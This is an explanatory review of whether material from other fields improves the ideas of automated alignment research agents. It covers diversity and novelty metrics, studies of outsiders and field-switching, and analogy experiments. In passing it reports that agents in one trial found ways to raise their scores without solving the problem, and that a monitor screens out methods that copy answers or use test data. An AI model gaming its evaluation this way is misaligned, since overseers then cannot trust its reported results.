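# Whether Exposure to Other Fields Improves Idea Generation in Automated Alignment Research

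## The question and how variety in ideas is measured

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of it is practical work in which researchers identify a way a model misbehaves, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong or adding facts that a document does not contain, and look for a training method that fixes the fault without making the model less capable. In each of two large trials in 2026, several automated alignment researchers (AARs) did this work side by side. An AAR is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments on an alignment problem with little human direction.

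Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user believes, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic, whose Claude models served as the agents, says the agents mostly settled on methods that the research literature already favoured. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in April 2026 and, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call a whole team's convergence on a few directions "entropy collapse". Convergence may do no harm if the favoured method is the best one available, but otherwise the team uses several agents' worth of computing on one agent's idea.

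People who run out of ideas often look at how another field handled a similar problem. Developers can try the same with AI agents through cross-domain exposure, which means giving them material from a field other than the problem's own. The question is whether this leads agents to better ideas or only to more varied ones.

### What an agent does in one loop

In Chen and colleagues' harness, four helper agents first search the literature and write a survey for the whole team. Each AAR then reads the survey and a leaderboard of the scores so far, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods. Before it has any results, it writes up the top one as a short paper with a motivation, a training objective and a data recipe. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data. If the code passes, the agent trains the target model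 for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum where the other agents can read it and reuse the code. The agent then starts again in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has already tried. It repeats this cycle, which researchers call hill-climbing, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

Wen and colleagues prescribed less of their agents' workflow, letting them form a hypothesis, run a quick check or train a model in any order. These agents also shared findings and code and sent their answers to a remote scorer.

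Outside material would most naturally enter at the reading step. The sharing step also affects variety, and it can probably either increase or reduce it. An agent that knows what its peers have tried can avoid repeating them, but it can also extend the code of whichever agent is winning.

The loop only works if something can score the result. Wen and colleagues use the term "outcome-gradable" for problems where an automatic score shows whether an idea worked. Theirs was weak-to-strong supervision: train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered,

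$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by the method} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

with each term an accuracy on test data the agents have not seen. If the weak teacher gets 60% right and the fully supervised strong model 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

A good deal of alignment research has no such score. Chen and colleagues give the examples of overseeing AI work that people cannot easily check and getting a model to report what it knows. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and that automating them could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. This limits what we can learn from the two trials about outside material. A fresh framing may help most with fuzzy problems,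 where nobody can easily check whether it helped.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that outside material improves idea generation can mean at least three things: that a set of ideas becomes more varied, that individual ideas become more novel, or that the ideas give better results when tested.

The claim about variety concerns a whole set of ideas, so supporting it requires two sets of equal size on the same problem, one produced with the outside material and one without. A third set, from a model given the same amount of outside text picked at random, would also help. Any change to a prompt shifts what a model writes, so without this control an experimenter can't tell whether the content of the other field had any effect.

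Novelty is how far an idea is from existing work, so measuring it requires comparing each idea with the literature. It is independent of variety, which describes how much the ideas in a set differ from each other. Nine agents could propose nine different textbook methods, which would be as varied as possible but not novel, or they could all propose the same unheard-of method, which would be novel but not varied.

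For better results, someone has to run the ideas, with equal budgets, and score them on data that the agents could not tune their methods to. (The agents of Wen and colleagues found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, so this last condition is a real one.)

It is reasonable to expect variety to improve results, because a team that tests its ideas and keeps the best one cares much more about the best score than the average. If the scores of untested ideas follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then on average the best of nine independent ideas scores about $\mu + 1.49\sigma$, while nine copies of one idea score $\mu$. In this simple model, material from other fields could make the typical idea worse and still help if it widened the spread enough.

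The model does not account for agents revising their ideas after each score, though. With revision, a team that starts with similar ideas may still reach a good method, and the ideas of a more varied team may converge within a few rounds. In the August 2026 trial, giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first but did not raise the final score. Whether a gain in variety improves results therefore has to be tested directly.

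### Counting method families

Both trials measured variety with Shannon entropy. An analyst sorts the ideas into families and takes the share $p_i$ of ideas in each family $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, including self-training, ensembles, data filtering and "other", and computed $H$ across the active agents at each step. $H$ is measured in bits, and is zero when every idea falls in one family and highest when the ideas are spread evenly across the families.

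Take nine agents. If each works on a different method, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. If seven work on one method and two on another,

$$H = -\tfrac{7}{9}\log_2\tfrac{7}{9} - \tfrac{2}{9}\log_2\tfrac{2}{9} \approx 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

The effective number of families, $2^H$, is easier to interpret than $H$ in bits. It is 9 in the even case and about 1.7 in the lopsided one.

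These figures depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between families, even when the agents' work stays the same. Suppose the seven agents using the popular method split into groups of three, two and two, each pursuing a different variant. If the analyst treats each variant as its own family, the counts become 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 (assuming the other two agents also differ from each other), and the entropy rises to 2.20 bits. If the analyst instead groups all nine agents under "training on imperfect labels", the entropy is zero.

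Chen and colleagues got different pictures of variety from two ways of sorting the same proposals. When they sorted by primary training technique, a single technique accounted for all the proposals on reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) and 96% of those on privacy violations. When they sorted by families taken from the literature on each failure, these were two of the three failures on which the agents "keep exploring to the end". Both descriptions are correct, and whether a team has collapsed depends on whether one cares about the training technique or the mechanism it serves.

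Raw entropy in bits also cannot be compared directly between the two trials, because the highest possible value grows with the number of families and the number of ideas counted. Eleven families would allow up to 3.46 bits, but nine agents can fill only nine families at a time, so their maximum is lower. Chen and colleagues used seven to ten families, depending on the failure, and measured entropy over a sliding window of 41 methods. They divided it by the maximum for each failure to get a figure between 0 and 1, which they call evenness.

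The "other" family is a problem for using this measure to test cross-domain exposure. A list of families drawn from the existing literature has no place for a method adapted from a field such as epidemiology. If outside material led nine agents to nine different methods that fit none of the named families, the sorter would put all nine under "other" and the entropy would be zero. Anyone running such a test would benefit from reading the methods sorted under "other".

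Entropy also treats all families as equally different. Data filtering and confidence weighting are similar (one drops doubtful examples, the other gives them less weight), but moving an agent from one to the other changes $H$ by as much as moving it to an unrelated family.

### Measuring distance between texts

The alternative is to skip the families and compare the texts. A language model converts each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The most popular measure averages the distance over all pairs in a set of $n$ ideas with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$:

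$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used average pairwise distance to compare AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research areas, and got 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the papers. It is hard to say how big this difference is because the scale has no natural unit and the average rises more slowly as variety grows. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) demonstrates this with sets made of equal groups that have nothing in common with one another. Counting each item's zero distance to itself, the average distance for $m$ such groups is $1 - 1/m$. Doubling the number of groups from two to four raises the average from 0.50 to 0.75, but doubling it from eight to sixteen raises the average only from 0.88 to 0.94.

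Friedman and Dieng proposed the Vendi score as a remedy. Put the similarity of every pair of ideas into an $n \times n$ table $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$, which add up to one. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all the ideas are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common, so it can be read as an effective number of distinct ideas. If similarity is 1 within a family and 0 between families, the score matches the effective numbers from the entropy example, 9 and 1.7. Its advantage over entropy is that it also accounts for similarity between families. If any two of the nine methods have a similarity of 0.5, the even team scores about 5.0 instead of 9, and the lopsided team 1.5 instead of 1.7. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents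 this sensitivity to similarity as the main contrast with older diversity indices from ecology, which require knowing how common each species is and ignore how alike the species are.

Neither measure assesses quality. Nine paragraphs of unrelated nonsense would score very well on both, and Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They split diversity into the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items fill them, and how far apart the categories lie. Then they built series of datasets in which only one of these changed, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data. On sentences from Wikipedia, its correlation with the right order fell to roughly half,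 and several alternatives beat it, including the Vendi score and a measure called graph entropy, which came out best overall. Su and colleagues recommend against using mean pairwise distance.

In the same tests, the distance between categories was the hardest property to detect across all the measures, and it is the one that material from a distant field would be expected to change. The choice of embedding model also altered the results. With one model, average pairwise distance responded weakly to both the number of categories and their evenness; with another, it responded reasonably well to both; with a third, it responded well to evenness but poorly to number. The tests used sets of 10,000 single sentences, so the ranking of measures may not hold for nine research proposals of several pages each.

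A cruder approach counts duplicates. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model produce 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics and called an idea a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea on the topic exceeded 0.8. The share of non-duplicates is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \cos(e_i, e_j) \le 0.8 \text{ for all } j < i \,\}\bigr|$$

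About 200 of the 4,000 ideas survived, or 5%. This figure is easy to explain, but it depends on a threshold that Si and colleagues chose by looking at examples, and two ideas with a similarity of 0.79 count as entirely separate. The share also falls as the set grows, because each later idea has more earlier ones it could duplicate. Equally repetitive models could have shares of 5% in a set of 4,000 and 50% in a set of 100, so the share can be compared fairly only between sets of equal size.

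### Judging novelty

Embeddings can also give a rough measure of novelty. Tang and Yang started each agent from five seed papers, averaged the papers' embeddings, and measured the cosine distance from that average to the agent's idea. The mean distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same seeds. This measure can overstate novelty when agents read material from other fields. A model that has just read about immune systems is likely to write about antibodies and infection, and this vocabulary moves the text away from the alignment literature even if the proposed training method is standard. Rewriting all ideas in the same plain format before embedding them would reduce this effect.

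The other method is to ask a judge. Chen and colleagues had language models with web search score each idea from 1 to 100 on dissimilarity from published work and, separately, on surprise. Surprise here means whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the idea. They scored the two separately because a method can be unlike anything published and still be obvious. More often, a judge sees two ideas and picks the more novel one. With $w$ wins and $t$ ties in $N$ comparisons, a system's score is $(w + t/2)/N$.

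Human judges are the usual standard, but an unreliable one. Si and colleagues used half of the reviews to pick the top and bottom quarter of their ideas, then checked those picks against the other half of the reviews. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best language-model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

Findings since 2024 conflict on how well models judge novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, asked experts and models which research questions were less obvious. Experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, and with the models as little as 22% of the time. The experts remarked that many generated questions were framed as research gaps but weren't very original. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that automated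 judges agree only weakly with experts, and that model ratings cluster in the upper middle of the scale while experts use the extremes. But *InsightPro* (2026) compared a much stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra, with three experts on 72 ideas. Averaged over six criteria, two of them about novelty, the model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. Weaker judges did worse, so some of the earlier failures may be due to earlier models.

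A judge that agrees with experts under one prompt may still change its verdict when the prompt is reworded. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, all older than GPT-6 Astra, on generated ideas and on conference papers whose reviewers had been unanimous about their originality. One prompt included the statement that conference reviewers had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not. Deleting that statement cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points on pairs of a human and a generated idea, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of them. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared two idea-generating systems, where there is no right answer, rewording the prompt moved the stronger system's share of wins by up to 29 points. A study that reports a 15-point gain in judged novelty from outside material should therefore show that the gain holds under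 a different prompt.

Letting the judge search the literature helped less than one might hope. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases where searching turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had accepted an idea that joined two concepts, as the human reviewers had, but dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients after seeing papers on each concept separately. Ten cases are weak evidence, but a method borrowed from another field is nearly always a combination of things already known separately, and a judge with this habit would mark it down for that reason alone.

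## Outsiders who solve problems and specialists who change fields

Researchers have used very large datasets on people to test whether outsiders can solve problems that a field's own experts cannot. The results seem to conflict. In prize contests, solvers from outside the problem's field do slightly better than those inside it, but in the published literature, scientists who move away from their own field do much worse than those who stay.

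### Problems that company laboratories could not solve

The best-known contest evidence comes from InnoCentive, a company that posts scientific problems online and offers prizes for solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. Most of the firms had tried to solve the problems themselves, some for several years. Anyone with internet access could register, and solvers did not know who else had entered. Each firm's scientists judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. The average prize was about $30,000.

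More than 14,000 people opened at least one full problem statement, 993 sent in a solution, and the firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved. Some winners came from fields the firms had not considered. One laboratory could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology seen in a research programme, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the firm. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field. In another case, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist each won a prize for the same problem with a different mechanism.

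These stories leave out the outsiders who failed. To compare winners with losers, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked solvers to place the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it).

People who enter a contest differ from people who don't, so the analysis has two stages. The first estimates the chance that each of 12,786 people who had opened a problem statement would submit a solution, using factors such as the size of the prize, whether the firm wanted laboratory results or only a written proposal, and whether the problem matched the person's stated interests. The second estimates the chance that a submission won, using the solver's gender, hours of work, familiarity with similar problems and distance from the problem. It also corrects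 for unobserved traits that affect both entering and winning.

Distance helped only slightly. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step up the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. Taken literally, six steps compound to about 21%, which would raise a solver's chance of winning from 12% (the sample average) to about 14%. The raw data suggest a somewhat larger effect, with a correlation of 0.088 between distance and winning, which works out to 1.6 percentage points per step, or nearly 10 points over the whole scale. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper on the same problems, also reports a 10% increase for solvers completely outside their field. But a correlation of 0.088 means that distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who won. When Jeppesen and Lakhani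 excluded solvers who had worked in teams, the p-value on distance rose from 0.05 to 0.11.

The measure of distance is also weak. Solvers rated their own distance after the contest, so winners may have exaggerated it. The average rating was 2.9, which means the typical entrant was working inside their own field. The first stage of the model also has a problem. It counts only the 320 survey respondents as having submitted, although 993 people did, so it partly predicts who answers surveys.

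The bigger difficulty is that solvers chose their problems. On average, 241 people read each full problem statement and 10 sent in a solution. A crystallographer who reads a toxicology problem and has nothing to offer moves on, so her failure is missing from the data. Jeppesen and Lakhani make this point themselves, and suspect that the true relationship is an inverted U, in which too much distance hurts, and that self-selection let them see only the rising side.

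Their finding on gender supports this suspicion. Women were less likely than men to submit a solution, but those who did were much more likely to win (the estimate is 23.4%, though it rests on seven women among the 39 winners). One explanation Jeppesen and Lakhani offer is that women entered only when they were very confident. The same could be true of outsiders. That would also fit with the winners' accounts of their methods, since 72.5% said they had built at least partly on existing solutions, either their own or other people's. They may have recognised a problem they already knew how to solve.

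In *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, Ihl, Kleer and Reerink showed scientists near or distant research problems at random instead of letting them choose. They estimated each problem's distance from a scientist using the topics of more than 900,000 papers. Scientists paid less attention to distant problems and wanted more money to work on them. The experiment measured willingness to work on a problem, not success at solving it, but it suggests that the outsiders who do enter an open contest are an unusual group.

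An automated alignment researcher that receives a paper from another field is in a different position from an InnoCentive solver, because nobody has checked that the paper is relevant. A closer parallel would be an agent that looks through many fields and keeps only the material in which it recognises a similar problem. (Experiments on analogy, which assign people their outside material, come nearer to the simpler case.)

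Insiders had also already failed to solve InnoCentive's problems. They had presumably tried the obvious methods, so another insider was likely to repeat one of their attempts. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that the firms may have favoured solutions that looked different from their own attempts. The results are therefore better evidence about what to do after the standard methods have failed than about where to start on a new problem.

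Lakhani and colleagues also found that a problem was more likely to be solved if it attracted people with a wider range of scientific interests. An increase of one standard deviation in that range raised the probability of a solution by 39%, while the number of submissions had no significant effect of its own. This effect is much larger than the one for individual distance, and it bears more directly on idea diversity because it concerns the whole set of solvers. Causation could partly run the other way, though, if problems that are easy to approach from many sides attract a wider range of people.

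### Scientists who move

Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, followed scientists over their careers and measured how far each new paper departed from the author's earlier work. They listed how often the new paper cites each journal, made the same list for the earlier papers, and compared the two:

$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \cos(\text{journals cited now}, \text{journals cited before})$$

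A pivot of 0 means the mix of journals has not changed, and a pivot of 1 means the two lists have no journal in common.

Papers with larger pivots tended to receive fewer citations. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with large pivots were under-represented even in the top 0.1%. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, and that the penalty has become more noticeable over time.

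Hill and colleagues found the penalty at all career stages and levels of productivity, which suggests that reputation is not the only cause. Readers in the new field may not cite newcomers they have never heard of, but scientists at the start of their careers are hardly known in their old field either, so they would lose little by moving if reputation fully explained the penalty. Hill and colleagues also found the penalty when outside events such as COVID-19 pushed or pulled scientists into new areas, so it does not depend on scientists choosing to leave a field where they were doing badly.

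The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had one evaluator review an earlier version of the paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the paper's data and broad applicability but thought it had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raised the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure movement. Timing seems the most important of these for idea generation. A scientist's first paper in a new field may do badly and still lead to a better third one, and a measure that scores each paper separately would record only the loss. Measuring by journal matters less for the largest pivots, since a scientist who stays in one field is unlikely to stop citing nearly all of its journals at once.

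### Surprising papers

Shi and Evans (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. They built a model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together in next year's papers, based on how close they are in the existing literature and how popular each one is. A paper counts as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising mix of journals were four times as likely as random papers to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Papers with the most surprising mix of keywords were twice as likely, and papers surprising in both ways were about five times as likely.

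They then asked who writes such papers. Authors with unusually mixed careers had somewhat more hits, as did teams with unusual mixes of backgrounds. The strongest predictor of a hit was what Shi and Evans call an expedition, in which authors publish in a journal far from those where they have published before. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely to be hits.

Shi and Evans find that scientists who move far from their own field write more hit papers, while Hill and colleagues find that they write fewer. However, the two studies measure distance differently. Shi and Evans look at where a paper is published, and Hill and colleagues look at what it cites. Suppose InnoCentive's crystallographer had written up her solution for a toxicology journal, citing the crystallography papers she always cites. The distance would be large by Shi and Evans's measure and very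 small by Hill and colleagues' measure. If she had instead retrained as a toxicologist and cited only toxicology papers, it would be large by both.

This suggests that researchers benefit from bringing their existing knowledge to a new audience, but not from abandoning that knowledge. The contest data also suggest this, since 55% of InnoCentive's winners drew on their own earlier work. The idea is still a conjecture, and testing it would require applying both measures to the same set of papers.

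There are other reasons to be careful with the figure of 3.5. Shi and Evans studied only papers that had passed peer review. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, that alone would make outsiders' published papers better than average. Expeditions also did not predict hits among patents. Shi and Evans attribute this partly to weak boundaries between fields of technology, which inventors cross so often that crossing one is no longer informative.

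Citation comparisons between fields also depend on how the analyst adjusts for each field's citation habits. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* supports the optimistic side, but it also describes an earlier study of Dutch physics in which interdisciplinary programmes had lower impact than core physics. The gap narrowed when the analysts used relative measures of impact instead of raw citations.

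Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, have the most useful data on how much unfamiliar material a paper should contain. They listed every pair of journals in each bibliography in 17.9 million papers and compared how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. This comparison gives each pair a z-score, which is positive if the pair is more common than expected by chance and negative if it is rarer. A paper's median z-score shows how conventional most of its references are, and its 10th-percentile z-score shows whether it also contains some unusual pairs.

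| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual tail |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional on the whole | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional on the whole | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The figures are the share of papers in each group that reached the top 5% by citations. Only 6.7% of papers were in the best group, which combined a very conventional core with some unusual pairs. Citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, whether or not they contained unusual pairs.

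This suggests that an alignment agent should add a small amount of outside material to a thorough survey of the alignment literature rather than replace the survey. The inference is loose, because a bibliography shows which journals an author cited but not where the idea came from, and scientists may add conventional references to reassure reviewers. Still, the pattern fits the conjecture about expeditions, since in both cases the author adds something unfamiliar to a body of knowledge they already have.

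### A model in which diversity beats ability

The evidence so far concerns individual solvers and papers, but automated alignment researchers work in teams. People who argue for diverse teams often cite a mathematical result. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, a paper from 2004, Hong and Page simulated agents searching a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three step lengths between 1 and 12. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value.

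Hong and Page ranked all the possible agents by how well they did alone. With steps of up to 12, a group of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, and a group of ten chosen at random reached 94.53. The best agents had similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, the random group's lead grew, with 96.08 against 93.52. When they kept the limit at 12 but put twenty agents in each group, the lead shrank to less than a point.

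They also proved that, at some group sizes, a random group beats a group of the best performers from a larger pool if three conditions hold: no agent always finds the best solution, every other solution has some agent who can improve on it, and one agent is better than all the rest. For any solution short of the best, a large enough random group will include someone who can improve on it, so the group never gets stuck. The top performers from a very large pool are all copies of the single best agent, so they all get stuck where that agent does.

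In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presents their paper as an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. A mathematician could reasonably be unimpressed by the theorem. One assumption guarantees that a large random group can always get unstuck, another guarantees that the best agent sometimes can't, and the proof then fills the expert group with copies of that agent. Hong and Page say that the copies are an artefact of the simplified version they present, and that in the general version the best agents are similar but not identical.

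Individual ability hardly varied in the simulation. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing a group at random instead of by ability made little difference to the group's average ability. The values on the ring are also random, so finding one good solution does not help an agent find others, and there is little for an agent to be expert in. On smoother landscapes, where good solutions lie near each other, groups of the best performers can outperform random groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that they cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability, although it may sometimes do so.

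The assumption that seems least plausible for people, that the best problem solvers are nearly identical, is quite reasonable for AI agents. Nine agents running on the same language model are nearly copies of one another, unlike a company's ten best toxicologists. The forum where alignment agents reuse each other's code also somewhat resembles Hong and Page's relay. The mechanism could therefore operate in such a team if outside material changes where an agent gets stuck, but Hong and Page's model doesn't show that it would. Agents that read different papers but search in the same way would still get stuck in the same places.

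### How many tries outsiders need

Weaker but more varied ideas can produce a better winner, but only with enough tries. Suppose that insiders' ideas have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that outsiders' ideas are worse on average, with a mean of −1, but more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both follow a normal distribution. The expected best of $n$ independent ideas is

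$$\mu + \sigma e_n$$

where $e_n$, which is 1.49 for nine ideas, is about 1.54 for ten and 2.75 for 200.

| | Best of 10 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 1.54 | 2.75 |
| Outsiders only | 1.31 | 3.12 |
| Half of each | 1.47 | 2.95 |

With ten tries the insiders win, and with 200 the outsiders do. The outsiders overtake when

$$e_n > \frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}} - \sigma_{\text{in}}} = \frac{1}{0.5} = 2$$

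which happens at about 28 tries. This number is very sensitive to the spread. If the outsiders' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, they would need close to 20,000 tries. A mixed group is a reasonable hedge for anyone who doesn't know the true figures, because it loses only 0.07 at ten tries and gains 0.20 at 200.

All this assumes that someone can identify the best idea. If a judge chooses the idea instead, and the judge's scores correlate with true quality at $r$ within each group, the expected quality of the chosen idea is $\mu + r\sigma e_n$. With 200 tries, the idea chosen from the outsiders is better on average only if $r$ is above about 0.73. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Agreement with experts is not the same as accuracy, but if a judge's $r$ were also 0.59, the expected quality of the chosen idea would be 1.62 for insiders and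 1.43 for outsiders, with 200 tries each. Each group would need about 1,700 tries for the outsiders to match the insiders at that accuracy.

InnoCentive satisfied both conditions fairly well. The firms had set criteria for a solution and had the expertise to check submissions against them. The count of ten submissions per problem may understate the number of tries, because about 241 people had read each problem and most had decided that they had nothing to contribute. Their decisions served as a first filter that took little effort.

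Automated alignment research on outcome-gradable problems also has a good judge, the automatic score, and a fair number of tries. If each method takes half an hour to train, five agents can test at most 480 in 48 hours. But most of these are revisions of earlier methods, and the formula counts only independent ideas. Five agents that each spend two days improving one initial idea make closer to five tries than 480. On fuzzy problems, where a judge has to rate written proposals, outsiders would probably do worse than specialists because their ideas are worse on average.

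### Evidence from the most-cited papers

If outsiders' work has a lower mean but a wider spread, it should be underrepresented among ordinary successes and overrepresented among the greatest ones. Citation data can test this prediction. With the numbers above, 5% of insiders' ideas and 3.9% of outsiders' ideas score above 1.64. Above 3.09, the shares are 0.1% for insiders and about 0.3% for outsiders.

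Hill and colleagues found no such pattern. Large pivots were under-represented even in the top 0.1%, where a wider spread should have been visible. The share reaching the top 5% fell from 7.4% to 2.2%, as it would if changing fields lowered average quality by 0.57 standard deviations and left the spread unchanged. In that case outsiders would never overtake insiders, however many tries they had. For scientists who change fields, the best evidence is therefore against the idea that a lower average comes with a better chance of a breakthrough.

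Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the most original work by newcomers may go unrecognised for longer than the data cover, but this effect would have to be very large to reverse the pattern. The evidence on surprising papers is more favourable. Shi and Evans found that surprising combinations had a larger advantage in the top 1% of papers than in the top 10%, as one would expect if they had more varied results. The extreme successes seem to come from unusual combinations of knowledge, which an author can produce without changing fields.

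An agent that reads outside material can keep what it knows about alignment, so the pivot penalty may overstate how much the material would hurt its work. The contest results may overstate the benefits, since solvers chose problems that suited them. Neither kind of study shows how outside material changes the spread of an agent's results. A trial could measure this by reporting the score of every method the agents tested, with and without the material, rather than only the average or the best score.

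## How a distant source changes an idea, in people and in language models

Experiments can separate the effect of outside material from the effect of who seeks it out, which studies of contests and careers can't easily do. Psychologists and design researchers have given people sources from another field and compared their ideas with those of people who got a different source or none. In 2026 one group also ran this comparison on language models.

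### Fixation and structure-mapping

A distant source is usually expected to help by reducing fixation, which Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* as a tendency to reuse known solutions from a single domain once a problem has a familiar framing. Examples can make fixation worse. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014) point out in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources* that designers sometimes copy undesirable features from existing designs. An AAR reads a literature survey and a leaderboard before it proposes anything, and both consist of existing solutions. If models fixate as people do, their fixation would start with this reading.

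A distant source only helps if something useful carries over from it. The standard account of what carries over is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. The theory treats an analogy as a match between a source and a target, and it separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect several. The sun and the nucleus of an atom are both round, which is a match of attributes. Each also attracts smaller bodies that orbit it, which is a match of relations. If an analogy pairs the source objects $a$ and $b$ with the target objects $a'$ and $b'$, a structural mapping carries over the relation

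$$R(a, b) \longrightarrow R(a', b')$$

and leaves the attributes of $a$ and $b$ behind.

The best analogies carry over a whole system of interdependent relations, because a gap in the target then stands out. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a planner compares city traffic with blood circulation. Veins have valves that stop blood flowing backwards, so the planner might look for places where traffic needs something similar.

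After reading about a battle, people tend to recall other stories about soldiers and tanks, even though they judge stories with the same underlying logic to be sounder matches. Expertise seems to help people think of the sounder matches. When researchers asked what a floating balloon is like, novices named other things in the air, such as kites, while expert geoscientists mostly named things that rise for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea.

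### Missing an analogy one already knows

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) reports the classic experiments on whether people can use an analogy from a distant field. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. Some participants had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress.

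| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| A general wants to capture a fortress | A doctor wants to destroy a tumour |
| Mines on every road blow up under a large force | A strong ray destroys the healthy tissue in its path |
| A small group cannot capture the fortress | A weak ray cannot destroy the tumour |
| The general sends small groups down different roads | The doctor aims weak rays from different directions |
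| The groups reach the fortress at the same time | The rays reach the tumour at the same time |

In one experiment, 76% of participants who read the story and were told it might contain a hint proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of those who had no story. Another group read a version in which the general splits up his army to stage a parade. The troops' movements were the same, but the general's problem no longer resembled the doctor's, and 49% of this group proposed converging rays.

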